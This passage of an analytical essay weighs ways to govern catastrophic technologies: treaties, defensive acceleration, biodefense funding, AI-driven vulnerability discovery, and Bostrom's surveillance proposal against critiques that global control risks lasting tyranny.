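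The outcome fits another of Hoffman's findings, that treaties tend to achieve less when more countries negotiate them. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that negotiators weaken the terms to satisfy everyone. The convention behind the Geneva talks has 128 members. Supporters of a ban on landmines left the same forum in the 1990s and wrote their own treaty. It was stronger, but the largest military powers did not join. Supporters of rules on autonomous weapons could also write their own treaty, with the same drawback.

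Two days after the Geneva decision, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged countries at a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, to develop within a year a broader framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that he suggested starting with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight. The main request in the summit's declaration is for governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in poorer countries. Neither the speech nor the declaration is binding.

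Negotiating an agreement within a year would be difficult but not impossible. Formal talks on the Montreal Protocol took about nine months, but they built on a general convention from 1985, and the main producing countries took part and knew which chemicals they wanted to limit. The Chemical Weapons Convention took negotiators in Geneva more than a decade. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) notes that Guterres leaves office at the end of December. His successor will therefore have to persuade the United States and China to join, and the two countries have not yet agreed on what a framework should limit.

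## Whether protective technology can keep pace

A government can protect its people with better vaccines or safer software even if its rivals refuse every treaty. These defenses also work against terrorists and secret weapons programs, which treaties rarely stop. But they have to be ready in time, so the order in which technologies arrive matters a great deal.

### The order of arrival

Bostrom proposed differential technological development in 2002. It means slowing the development of dangerous technologies, especially those that threaten human survival, and speeding up the development of technologies that protect people from nature or from other inventions. Narrow research bans, such as the one proposed for mirror bacteria, are one way to slow a dangerous technology. Among protective technologies, Bostrom would speed up the development of systems that detect disease outbreaks or hidden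 weapons programs.

Bostrom argues that the order in which technologies arrive can matter even if every possible technology is eventually invented. Suppose a new weapon will exist in five years and a defense against it in 15, and that the weapon has a 1 percent chance each year of causing a global catastrophe until the defense exists. The chance of catastrophe during the ten unprotected years is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10 percent. If extra research made the defense available in eight years instead of 15, only three years would be unprotected, and the chance would fall to about 3 percent.

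The principle offers no lasting solution where protection is much harder to develop than the weapon, or where attackers keep the advantage no matter how far both technologies advance. If no defense were possible in the example, the annual risk would accumulate to 63 percent over a century. Bostrom thinks nuclear weapons may be a case like this.

It can also be hard to tell which technologies are protective, because a defense can make attacking more tempting. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defenses. Each feared that the other might strike first and then use its defenses to stop whatever missiles the victim had left.

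### Buterin's defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, developed his own version of the idea, which he calls d/acc, for "defensive acceleration." In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he argued that the direction of technology matters as well as its speed, and that pursuing profit won't automatically lead in the right direction. Unlike Bostrom, he insists that defenses should not give more power to a central authority. He thinks free societies do best when defense is easy, and he expects people to fight until the strongest takes over when attack is easy.

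In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) imagined a pandemic in 2042 that people stop without lockdowns. Buildings filter their air, pocket devices detect the virus, and 60 percent of people wear a mask when the device warns them and stay home if they test positive. Invented numbers show why he combines these measures. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others. If 60 percent of people took precautions that completely stopped them from infecting others, the average would fall to 1.2 and the epidemic would still grow. If air filters also halved transmission, the average would fall to 0.6 and the epidemic would die out.

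Buterin thought the strongest objection was that superintelligence might arrive within a few years, before anyone could build such defenses. He suggested two ways to gain time. The first is to make owners of computers and other equipment liable if an AI hacks it and uses it to cause a disaster, so that they have a strong reason to secure it. The second, if liability were not enough, is to create a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies all signed an approval every week. The approval would cover every chip or none, so a government could not quietly exempt its armed forces.

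Buterin called both measures temporary because he expects laptops to be able to do what only supercomputers can do today within about five years. The chip scheme would also need an agreement that the major powers have so far not reached. It is hard to reconcile with his distrust of central power, because it would let any one of three institutions shut down most of the world's AI.

In his latest statement, *Contra Scott on SURA* (November 28, 2026), Buterin attacked a plan, defended by the blogger Scott Alexander, for safety-minded companies to race ahead and use their lead to make a powerful AI safe before rivals catch up. According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), Buterin would instead spread defensive AI tools so widely that no organization had a decisive advantage. He also suggested storing the parts of a model in different countries,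 so that no single organization controlled all of it. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) reports that he wants public access to models, cryptographic checks and oversight across borders.

Public access gives attackers the same models as defenders, so the plan can make people safer only where defenders gain more from them than attackers do and somebody pays to build the defenses.

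### Who pays for defenses

A company that develops a vaccine against a biological weapon may never sell it. Suppose development costs $1 billion, and there is a 10 percent chance of an attack that would bring $5 billion in sales. Expected sales are $500 million, so the company would lose money on average. But if the vaccine would prevent $1 trillion of damage in an attack, its expected value to society is $100 billion, a hundred times its cost.

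A government can create a market for a vaccine by promising to buy it, as the United States did with Project BioShield in 2004. Congress set aside $5.6 billion over ten years, but as Hughes noted, drug companies doubted that sales to government stockpiles would be profitable enough. They had some reason to, because during the 2001 anthrax attacks American officials had threatened to override Bayer's patent on the antibiotic Cipro, and the company cut its price. BioShield also paid mainly on delivery, so companies bore most of the risk of failure. Its first large contract, $877 million for an anthrax vaccine, went to a small firm, VaxGen. The government canceled the contract in December 2006 after VaxGen missed a deadline.

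That month Congress created the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which Hughes had described as a plan. BARDA pays companies as they reach development goals. It has since helped bring dozens of products to approval, and in 2020 it helped finance several Covid-19 vaccines. Its record is good evidence that public money can overcome the reluctance Hughes described.

Funding has been less reliable between emergencies. American biodefense programs had paid for a smallpox vaccine that also protects against mpox, a related disease. By the time mpox spread in 2022, millions of doses had expired and only a few thousand were ready for use in the country. In August 2025 the government began winding down 22 BARDA projects, worth about $500 million, on mRNA vaccines, the type developed fastest against Covid-19. The president's budget proposal for 2026 would have cut BARDA's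 funding by $361 million.

Private investors could fill part of the gap. The essay *biodefense biologics bombs* calls biological threats a neglected market opportunity for venture capital, though it accepts that some defenses suit investors better than others. Three young companies, Valthos, Red Queen Bio and Aclid, have raised a combined $49 million, about a tenth of the value of the mRNA projects. Governments may still have to be their main customers.

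Buterin has worked on another source of money, quadratic funding, in which a central fund tops up small donations so that a project receives the square of the sum of the donations' square roots. A project with 100 donors who each give $1 would receive $10,000, but one with a single donor who gives $100 would receive only $100. This rewards defenses that benefit many people a little. Buterin acknowledges that it can become a popularity contest in which obscure but essential projects get nothing, and many defenses are of that kind.

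Hughes made an exception for antivirus software, which companies sell at a profit. Its customers face attacks all the time and can see what they are paying for. Markets are much worse at funding protection against an attack that has never happened.

### Finding, fixing and deploying

Software is a favorable test for defensive technology because defenders have funding and constant practice. AI now helps both attackers and defenders. The security expert Schneier writes in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* that current models are "getting really good" at finding and exploiting software flaws.

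Defenders can't count on a long lead when a developer restricts access to an AI model. Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model to give defenders a head start, but Schneier reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was already on general release, to be comparable. He also reports that the company Aisle reproduced Anthropic's published results with smaller, cheaper models.

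AI has made security flaws much easier to find. Researchers had recorded more than 100,000 in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. The security firm VulnCheck credits most of the increase to AI. Attackers exploited only about 1.4 percent of the flaws, a share that has hardly changed. Attacks have therefore not grown faster than discoveries, but the number of exploited flaws has still roughly doubled, to about 1,400.

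Fixing software flaws is slower than finding them with AI. Infosecurity Magazine reported in November that VulnCheck had examined Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI. It counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to maintainers, so about 4 percent of the total were marked as fixed. Some of the reports may have been recent, and maintainers may have fixed flaws without anyone updating the ledger. Still, maintainers have to check each report and write a fix that doesn't break anything else, and many of them are volunteers.

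After developers release a fix, users have to install it. On October 21, the developers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70 percent of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Researchers had reported the flaws after audits that used OpenAI and Google models. Word had leaked early, and the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites. By October 26, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass attacks, according to SC Media UK.

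The PHP case is encouraging, because defenders found the flaws and released the fixes before any known mass attack. That doesn't mean most websites were safe by then. A published fix also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw. In March 2017, Microsoft released a fix for a flaw in Windows. Two months later, the WannaCry program used that flaw to infect more than 200,000 computers whose owners had not installed the fix, including some in British hospitals.

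Encryption has a similar delay. On December 2, 2026, American security agencies warned that AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some encryption in current use (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. Experts said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption (Geller 2026, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*).

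In 2024, the United States published standards for encryption that should resist quantum computers, but many systems still don't use it. The National Security Agency urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to move faster, and eight technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, supported a faster transition (Paoletto, 2026, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*). *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) argues that readiness depends on being able to replace an algorithm quickly, since any of them might turn out to be weak. But even a quick replacement can't protect secret messages that a spy has already recorded and may be able to decrypt years later.

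Vitalik Buterin is optimistic that AI will help defenders more than attackers in the long run. EtherWorld's *Vitalik Buterin Predicts AI-Secured Blockchain Future* (2026) describes his hope for formal verification, in which a computer checks a mathematical proof that a program does what its specification requires. Attackers gain nothing by searching faster for flaws that a proof has ruled out. Buterin would verify the most important parts of a system and isolate the rest. This could end the race between attackers and defenders to find some flaws, but a proof can't help if the specification is wrong or an employee gives away a password. Most existing software has no such proof.

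### Days, months and minutes

Vaccines take much longer to develop and distribute than software fixes. Scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain authorized the first vaccine to have passed large trials 326 days later, a record for speed. By the end of 2021, nearly 60 percent of the world's people had received a dose, but fewer than 10 percent of people in the poorest countries had.

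An engineered virus could spread faster than researchers could develop a vaccine. If 1,000 people were infected when doctors noticed it, and the number doubled every three days, infections would exceed the world's population after 23 doublings, or about 69 days. Real epidemics slow down as people become immune or avoid one another, but much of the harm could come before any vaccine. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, wants to cut development to 100 days, which would still be too slow in this example. If masks and clean air stretched the doubling time to nine days, the same growth would take about 200 days, leaving about 100 days to distribute the vaccine.

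No adequate defense exists against a large nuclear attack. The main American defense against long-range missiles, which take about 30 minutes to arrive, has 44 interceptors. It is meant for a small attack by a country like North Korea and has succeeded in only a little over half of its tests. If Russia launched the 1,550 warheads that New START allowed, even a defense that stopped 90 percent of them would let 155 through. An attacker can also add decoys more cheaply than a defender can add interceptors, so spending more on defense may not let the defender catch up.

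| Threat | Time to develop a defense | Time to deploy it | Time before an attack becomes catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaw | Often days | Days to years | Most attacks never do |
| New pandemic virus | 326 days for Covid-19 | A year or more | Possibly weeks or months |
| Large nuclear attack | No adequate defense exists | Not applicable | About 30 minutes |

### When a society can rely on defense

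People can repair the damage from most software attacks and then develop a defense against the next one. If the first attack would destroy society, the defense has to be in place beforehand.

Let *D* be the time from now until a defense is developed and deployed, and *A* the time until the first attack that society could not survive without it. Some attacks also leave a period *G* between their start and the point at which a defense can no longer prevent the catastrophe. Relying on defense then requires

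*D* < *A* + *G*.

For a nuclear attack, *G* is at most half an hour. For a pandemic, it may be several weeks, and air filters and masks make it longer. The defense must also work well enough for people to survive the attack, and someone has to maintain the defense, as the expired smallpox vaccine shows.

Nobody knows in advance when an attack with a virus will come. If the chance of one is 1 percent a year, a defense that takes 10 years to develop has about a 90 percent chance of being ready before the attack, and one that takes 30 years has about a 74 percent chance. Governments therefore have good reason to start early on defenses that work against many attacks, such as clean indoor air, because they can build these without knowing which virus is coming.

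Superintelligent AI is harder to prepare for. Developers can test defenses against weaker systems, but they might not be able to test them fully against a superintelligent one until it attacks. Mirror bacteria pose a similar problem. WHO doubts that every species could be protected from them, and researchers can't test a complete defense without making the organism.

When a defense would take longer to develop than the threat, governments may have to slow work on the threat as well as speed up work on the defense. If a dangerous technology is five years away and an adequate defense is ten years away, a government that can't speed up the defense would need to delay the technology by at least five years, and every other country able to build the technology would need to do the same.

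## Whether global control would be a greater danger

Holding back a technology everywhere until a defense is ready would require power over every country, and possibly over every person. Some critics fear that power more than the technologies it is meant to control.

Bostrom described the most extreme version, which he called the "High-tech Panopticon" after an eighteenth-century prison design that let a guard watch any prisoner at any time. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. AI analyzes the video and sound to work out what the wearer is doing. If it detects something suspicious, an officer at a "patriot monitoring station" watches the feed and can question the wearer or send the police or a drone. Software blurs intimate parts of the body and can hide faces unless they are needed for an investigation. People may take off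 the tag only in places that have enough sensors of their own. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names as a reminder of how a government might use the system.

### People whom punishment can't deter

The system is meant for a world in which almost anyone could make a weapon of mass destruction from ordinary materials. Once the method was public, governments could not take back the knowledge or confiscate the materials. The threat of prison or death would still stop most people, but not those who wanted to destroy civilization whatever happened to them. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million is like this, which would mean at least 8,000 people worldwide. Nobody knows who they are, so the police would have to watch everyone and intervene while an attack was still being prepared.

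The figure is a guess, but such people do exist. Bostrom points out that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and the terrorist group al-Qaeda both tried to get nuclear and biological weapons and would probably have used them.

Surveillance would have to be almost perfect to stop every attack. If 8,000 people each tried once to destroy a city and the police stopped 99 percent of them, 80 attacks would still succeed. If each instead tried to release a virus able to kill billions, stopping 99.99 percent would still leave a 55 percent chance that at least one person succeeded. To reduce that chance to 1 percent, the police could miss only about one attempt in 800,000.

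One country without surveillance could make a global surveillance system fail. Bostrom compares a state that refused to monitor its citizens, even out of respect for their privacy, to a failed state that shelters terrorists. He thinks an effective global institution would have to make such states comply, so the plan would involve controlling governments as well as monitoring individuals.

Innocent people would also suffer from mistakes. Bostrom expects that after a few great cities were destroyed, the public would support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. If there were 8,000 plotters, that would mean 800,000 innocent prisoners.

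Governments would need much less surveillance if the weapon required a specialized laboratory. If only a million people had the necessary training and equipment, one in a million of them would be one person, and governments could vet laboratory workers instead of watching everyone. Bostrom himself suggests starting with such partial measures. Other defenses might also make the tags unnecessary. A commenter on the essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* argued that very good vaccines or protective equipment could deal with an easily made biological weapon.

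### What it would cost

Bostrom calculates that monitoring everyone would cost less than 1 percent of world GDP if the price fell to about $140 per person per year. For the roughly 7.6 billion people alive in 2018, the total would have been about $1.1 trillion. That is more than 1 percent of that year's world GDP at market exchange rates, which was about $86 trillion. It is less than 1 percent only at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries and gives a world GDP of roughly $130 trillion.

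This correction hardly affects Bostrom's argument, because governments spent about $1.8 trillion on their armed forces in 2018 and could have afforded the system. The $140 price is a bigger weakness, because it is hypothetical and would have to cover the tags, the data and the officers' pay. But he also expects savings on police, courts and prisons, because many crimes would almost disappear.

Governments could build a system of global control early and keep it mostly switched off, since a dangerous discovery might leave no time to build one. Bostrom admits that this would create a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism", because a later government could switch it on. He replies that a careful project begun in a calm period might prevent a worse one begun in a panic. That is possible, but a panicking government could also take over the careful project.

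### Tyranny without rivals

The economist Bryan Caplan thinks a world government could become a tyranny that nobody could end. His chapter on this appeared in a 2008 book on global catastrophic risks that Bostrom co-edited, and he published extracts on Econlib (2005). Totalitarian governments, which try to control every part of people's lives, have so far been fairly short-lived. Hitler's lasted less than 13 years and ended in military defeat. The Soviet and Chinese governments became much less murderous after Stalin and Mao died. Caplan asks whether this was inevitable or just luck.

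Caplan argued that a totalitarian government lasts only if each leader's successor still believes in it. As long as freer countries exist, it has to expose its future leaders to foreign ideas or fall behind its rivals, and those ideas can destroy their faith in the system. A world government would have no rivals to keep up with, and no foreign army could overthrow it. Caplan therefore warned people who want to unite the world against catastrophe that "unification itself is the greater threat" (quoted on Econlib, 2008).

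Another objection, made in the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government*, is that people harmed by a world government could not "vote with their feet" because they would have no other country to flee to. About three million East Germans had fled to the West by 1961, when their government built the Berlin Wall to stop others from leaving.

*Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a guide from the career advice group 80,000 Hours, lists three things that have ended totalitarian governments: foreign rivals, resistance at home and failures of succession. A Vietnamese invasion, for example, removed the Khmer Rouge from power after they had killed about a quarter of Cambodia's population in four years. A world government would have no foreign rivals, and universal surveillance could make it impossible to organize resistance. AI might solve the problem of succession, because a dictator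 could leave the state to a system that never died or changed its goals.

Rival states have not always been enough to end a dictatorship, though. The Kim family has ruled North Korea for more than 75 years with a free and much richer country next door. In a comment on Caplan's 2005 post, Herb Kahler argued that a world government would also lack a foreign enemy, the usual excuse for taking extraordinary powers. That is a fair point, but Stalin and the Khmer Rouge found plenty of supposed enemies at home.

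A lasting tyranny could also arise without a world government. 80,000 Hours thinks the most likely route may be a totalitarian group taking over one of today's great powers. A country far ahead in AI might then dominate the others by force. A global agency that prevented a race for that kind of dominance could make tyranny less likely.

Caplan estimated a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and then last for at least another thousand. That is about 0.5 percent per century if the risk is spread evenly, and he told Econlib readers not to lose sleep over his argument. 80,000 Hours puts the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1 percent, based on what it calls a highly simplified calculation. Neither estimate has much evidence behind it or shows how much a particular global agency would add to the danger.

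### Lerner, Hanson and Ćirković

Lerner is more worried about the people who would run a global body. He thinks a noble mission could make them overconfident and willing to override dissent, and he warns of a world government with modern technology, "emboldened by a crusading faith to save Mankind." He has some reason to worry, since the political scientist Mark Beeson, whom he quotes, argued that climate change requires "good authoritarianism." But Lerner also says that nobody could expect a global institution to act decisively, which is hard to reconcile with his fear of it. Both could be true if the institution responded slowly to new dangers but acted quickly to protect its own power.

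In his Overcoming Bias post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson complains that Bostrom looked for new benefits of stronger government without looking equally hard for new dangers. Hanson also doubts the threat itself, writing that he has "yet to see anyone show a data series" in which small groups become able to do more damage over time. Anders Sandberg, Bostrom's co-author on the unilateralist's curse, had looked for such a trend and found no strong one. Citing the legal warning that "bad cases make bad law", Hanson argues that policies designed for extreme and unlikely scenarios may work badly the rest of the time.

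The history of Aum Shinrikyo partly supports him. The cult had money and trained scientists, yet its best-known attack, the 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway, killed only about a dozen people. The lack of a trend is a good reason to doubt that the danger has been growing steadily. It is weaker evidence against a sudden discovery, which would not show up in the data until someone made it.

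Bostrom calls people willing to destroy civilization the "apocalyptic residual". In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković suggests that "a significant fraction of the apocalyptic residual is radicalized by totalitarianism". The Ye Wenjie of the title is a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. Ćirković fears a vicious circle in which surveillance becomes oppressive, oppression creates more would-be destroyers, and governments respond with more surveillance.

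His main example is fictional, so the claim that surveillance would radicalize people is a hypothesis. How much radicalization would matter depends on how many attackers the surveillance stops. If it stopped 80 percent of 8,000 attackers, 1,600 would get through. But if it also made five times as many people want to attack, 8,000 would get through, the same number as without surveillance. A system that stopped 99 percent would still help unless the number of attackers grew a hundredfold. Radicalization is therefore a strong objection to surveillance that misses many attackers. It is a weaker objection to nearly perfect surveillance, though such a system would also be the most useful to a tyrant.

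Ćirković accepts that the world might turn out to need something like the tags, and he does not accuse Bostrom of wanting tyranny. But he would first try to turn people away from extremism and map possible technologies, so that governments could see dangerous ones coming and avoid them. The map could help with dangers that scientists can predict, such as mirror bacteria. It could also show attackers where to look. Bostrom notes that research into risks can spread dangerous information.

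### Openness as a safeguard

Hughes responded to the worry that global control would threaten freedom by saying that he thought open societies are easier to monitor. He pointed out that people under authoritarian governments can't organize or speak up about suspicious patterns of disease. In January 2020, police in Wuhan, China, reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about a new illness, which turned out to be Covid-19.

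This is a good reason not to give up press freedom or the right to protest for the sake of safety. But openness works best when many people can see the problem, such as an outbreak or a company's carelessness. It does little against one person working alone at home, which is the threat the tags are meant to address. Hughes also wanted penalties that could include military force, and openness within a country doesn't prevent a global agency from abusing that power.

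### Designs with limited powers

Caplan's argument is about world government, which would have far more power than an inspection agency. The IAEA has no army and cannot tax anyone or close a border. Its members remain rivals, and their citizens can still move abroad. The danger grows as a global body takes over more of the powers that now belong to states, so supporters can try to limit which powers it gets.

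One way to limit a global authority is to give it a narrow mandate. Bostrom's argument for such an authority supports only the power to stop acts that nearly everyone condemns and to settle international disputes that could devastate civilization. It does not justify global control of trade, speech or ordinary crime. Officials may still stretch the mandate, so a court or the member states would have to enforce its limits.

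Another is to divide authority. Bostrom suggests a surveillance system that works only if several independent parties give permission, and that shows officials only the information they need. Suppose that a would-be tyrant has a 10 percent chance of controlling any one party, and that each party has a 10 percent chance of wrongly refusing permission in an emergency:

| Who must agree | Chance that a tyrant controls the system | Chance that it fails in an emergency |
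|---|---|---|
| One party | 10% | 10% |
| All of three parties | 0.1% | 27% |
| Any two of three parties | 2.8% | 2.8% |

Requiring all three parties to agree protects best against tyranny, but the system then fails in more than a quarter of emergencies. Requiring any two to agree is better than relying on a single party, both for preventing tyranny and for responding to emergencies. These figures assume that the parties are independent, but a dictator who controlled the army could probably take over all three at once.

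Expiry dates can be a weak safeguard. When the US Congress passed the Patriot Act in October 2001, it set 16 surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent and extended the other two, which lasted until March 2020 apart from a brief lapse in June 2015. An expiry date would be more effective if renewal required a large majority of member states, because a minority could then end the powers, though it could do so even while the danger remained.

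### Whether a safe body could enforce anything

A body with limited powers could still enforce rules against companies, laboratories and smaller states, as long as the major powers supported it. It would not need its own troops, because members could cut off trade with violators or deny them chips and laboratory equipment. Past treaties worked in much the same way. This arrangement would preserve independent states, as Caplan wants.

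A global body could not stop a great power determined to develop a dangerous technology unless it were stronger than that power. If it were strong enough to compel the United States or China, no state could restrain it. Bostrom mentions that a global institution might keep its own nuclear weapons in case a country secretly rebuilt some after disarmament. Anyone who seized that institution would have the world's only nuclear arsenal.

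A global body weak enough not to be a danger itself can't guarantee protection from the most powerful states. It could still reduce the danger from everyone else, and it could help great powers that want to restrain themselves but don't trust one another.

### Comparing the two dangers

Global control is worth having if

*ΔP*(catastrophe) × *H*(catastrophe) > *ΔP*(tyranny) × *H*(tyranny) + *K*.

The first *ΔP* is how much control lowers the probability of a global catastrophe, and the second is how much it raises the probability of a lasting tyranny. *H* is the harm each outcome would do, and *K* is the running cost of control. All the terms need a common unit, such as lives. Caplan's 2008 post uses a standard value of $10 million per life, so $1.1 trillion a year for a century equals 11 million lives.

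All the other numbers in the table are invented. Both sets cover universal surveillance over a century and are based on the assumption that a lasting tyranny would be as bad as two billion deaths.

| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the probability of catastrophe | 5 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| Harm of a catastrophe | 1.2 billion lives | 1.2 billion lives |
| **Expected gain** | **60 million lives** | **60 million lives** |
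| Rise in the probability of lasting tyranny | 1 percentage point | 3 percentage points |
| Harm of a lasting tyranny | 2 billion lives | 2 billion lives |
| Expected loss from tyranny | 20 million lives | 60 million lives |
| Running cost | 11 million lives | 11 million lives |
| **Expected loss** | **31 million lives** | **71 million lives** |

Sets A and B differ only by two percentage points in the probability of tyranny, yet surveillance is worthwhile in A and harmful in B. The verdict changes at about 2.5 points, and nobody can estimate such a probability that precisely. The harm of tyranny is just as uncertain, because it depends on how long the tyranny lasts and how bad life under it would be compared with death. Surveillance could even have the opposite effects to those assumed. If Ćirković is right, it might make a catastrophe more likely, and if a global body prevented one country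 from dominating the rest, surveillance might make tyranny less likely.

A narrower agency could do better than universal surveillance under this uncertainty. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that it lowered the probability of catastrophe by only 2 points, raised that of tyranny by 0.1 points and cost $10 billion a year. Its expected gain would be 24 million lives and its expected loss about 2 million, for a net gain of about 22 million. If sets A and B were equally likely, universal surveillance would have an average net gain of only 9 million.

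The comparison would change if somebody discovered an easy way to kill billions. If universal surveillance then lowered the probability of catastrophe by 50 percentage points, it would be worth having even if it raised the probability of tyranny by 20. Until there is evidence of such a weapon, governments have better reason to start with a narrow agency, because they could expand it later, while people under a world tyranny might never be able to end it. Waiting is risky because, as Bostrom pointed out, the evidence might arrive only days before the first attack.
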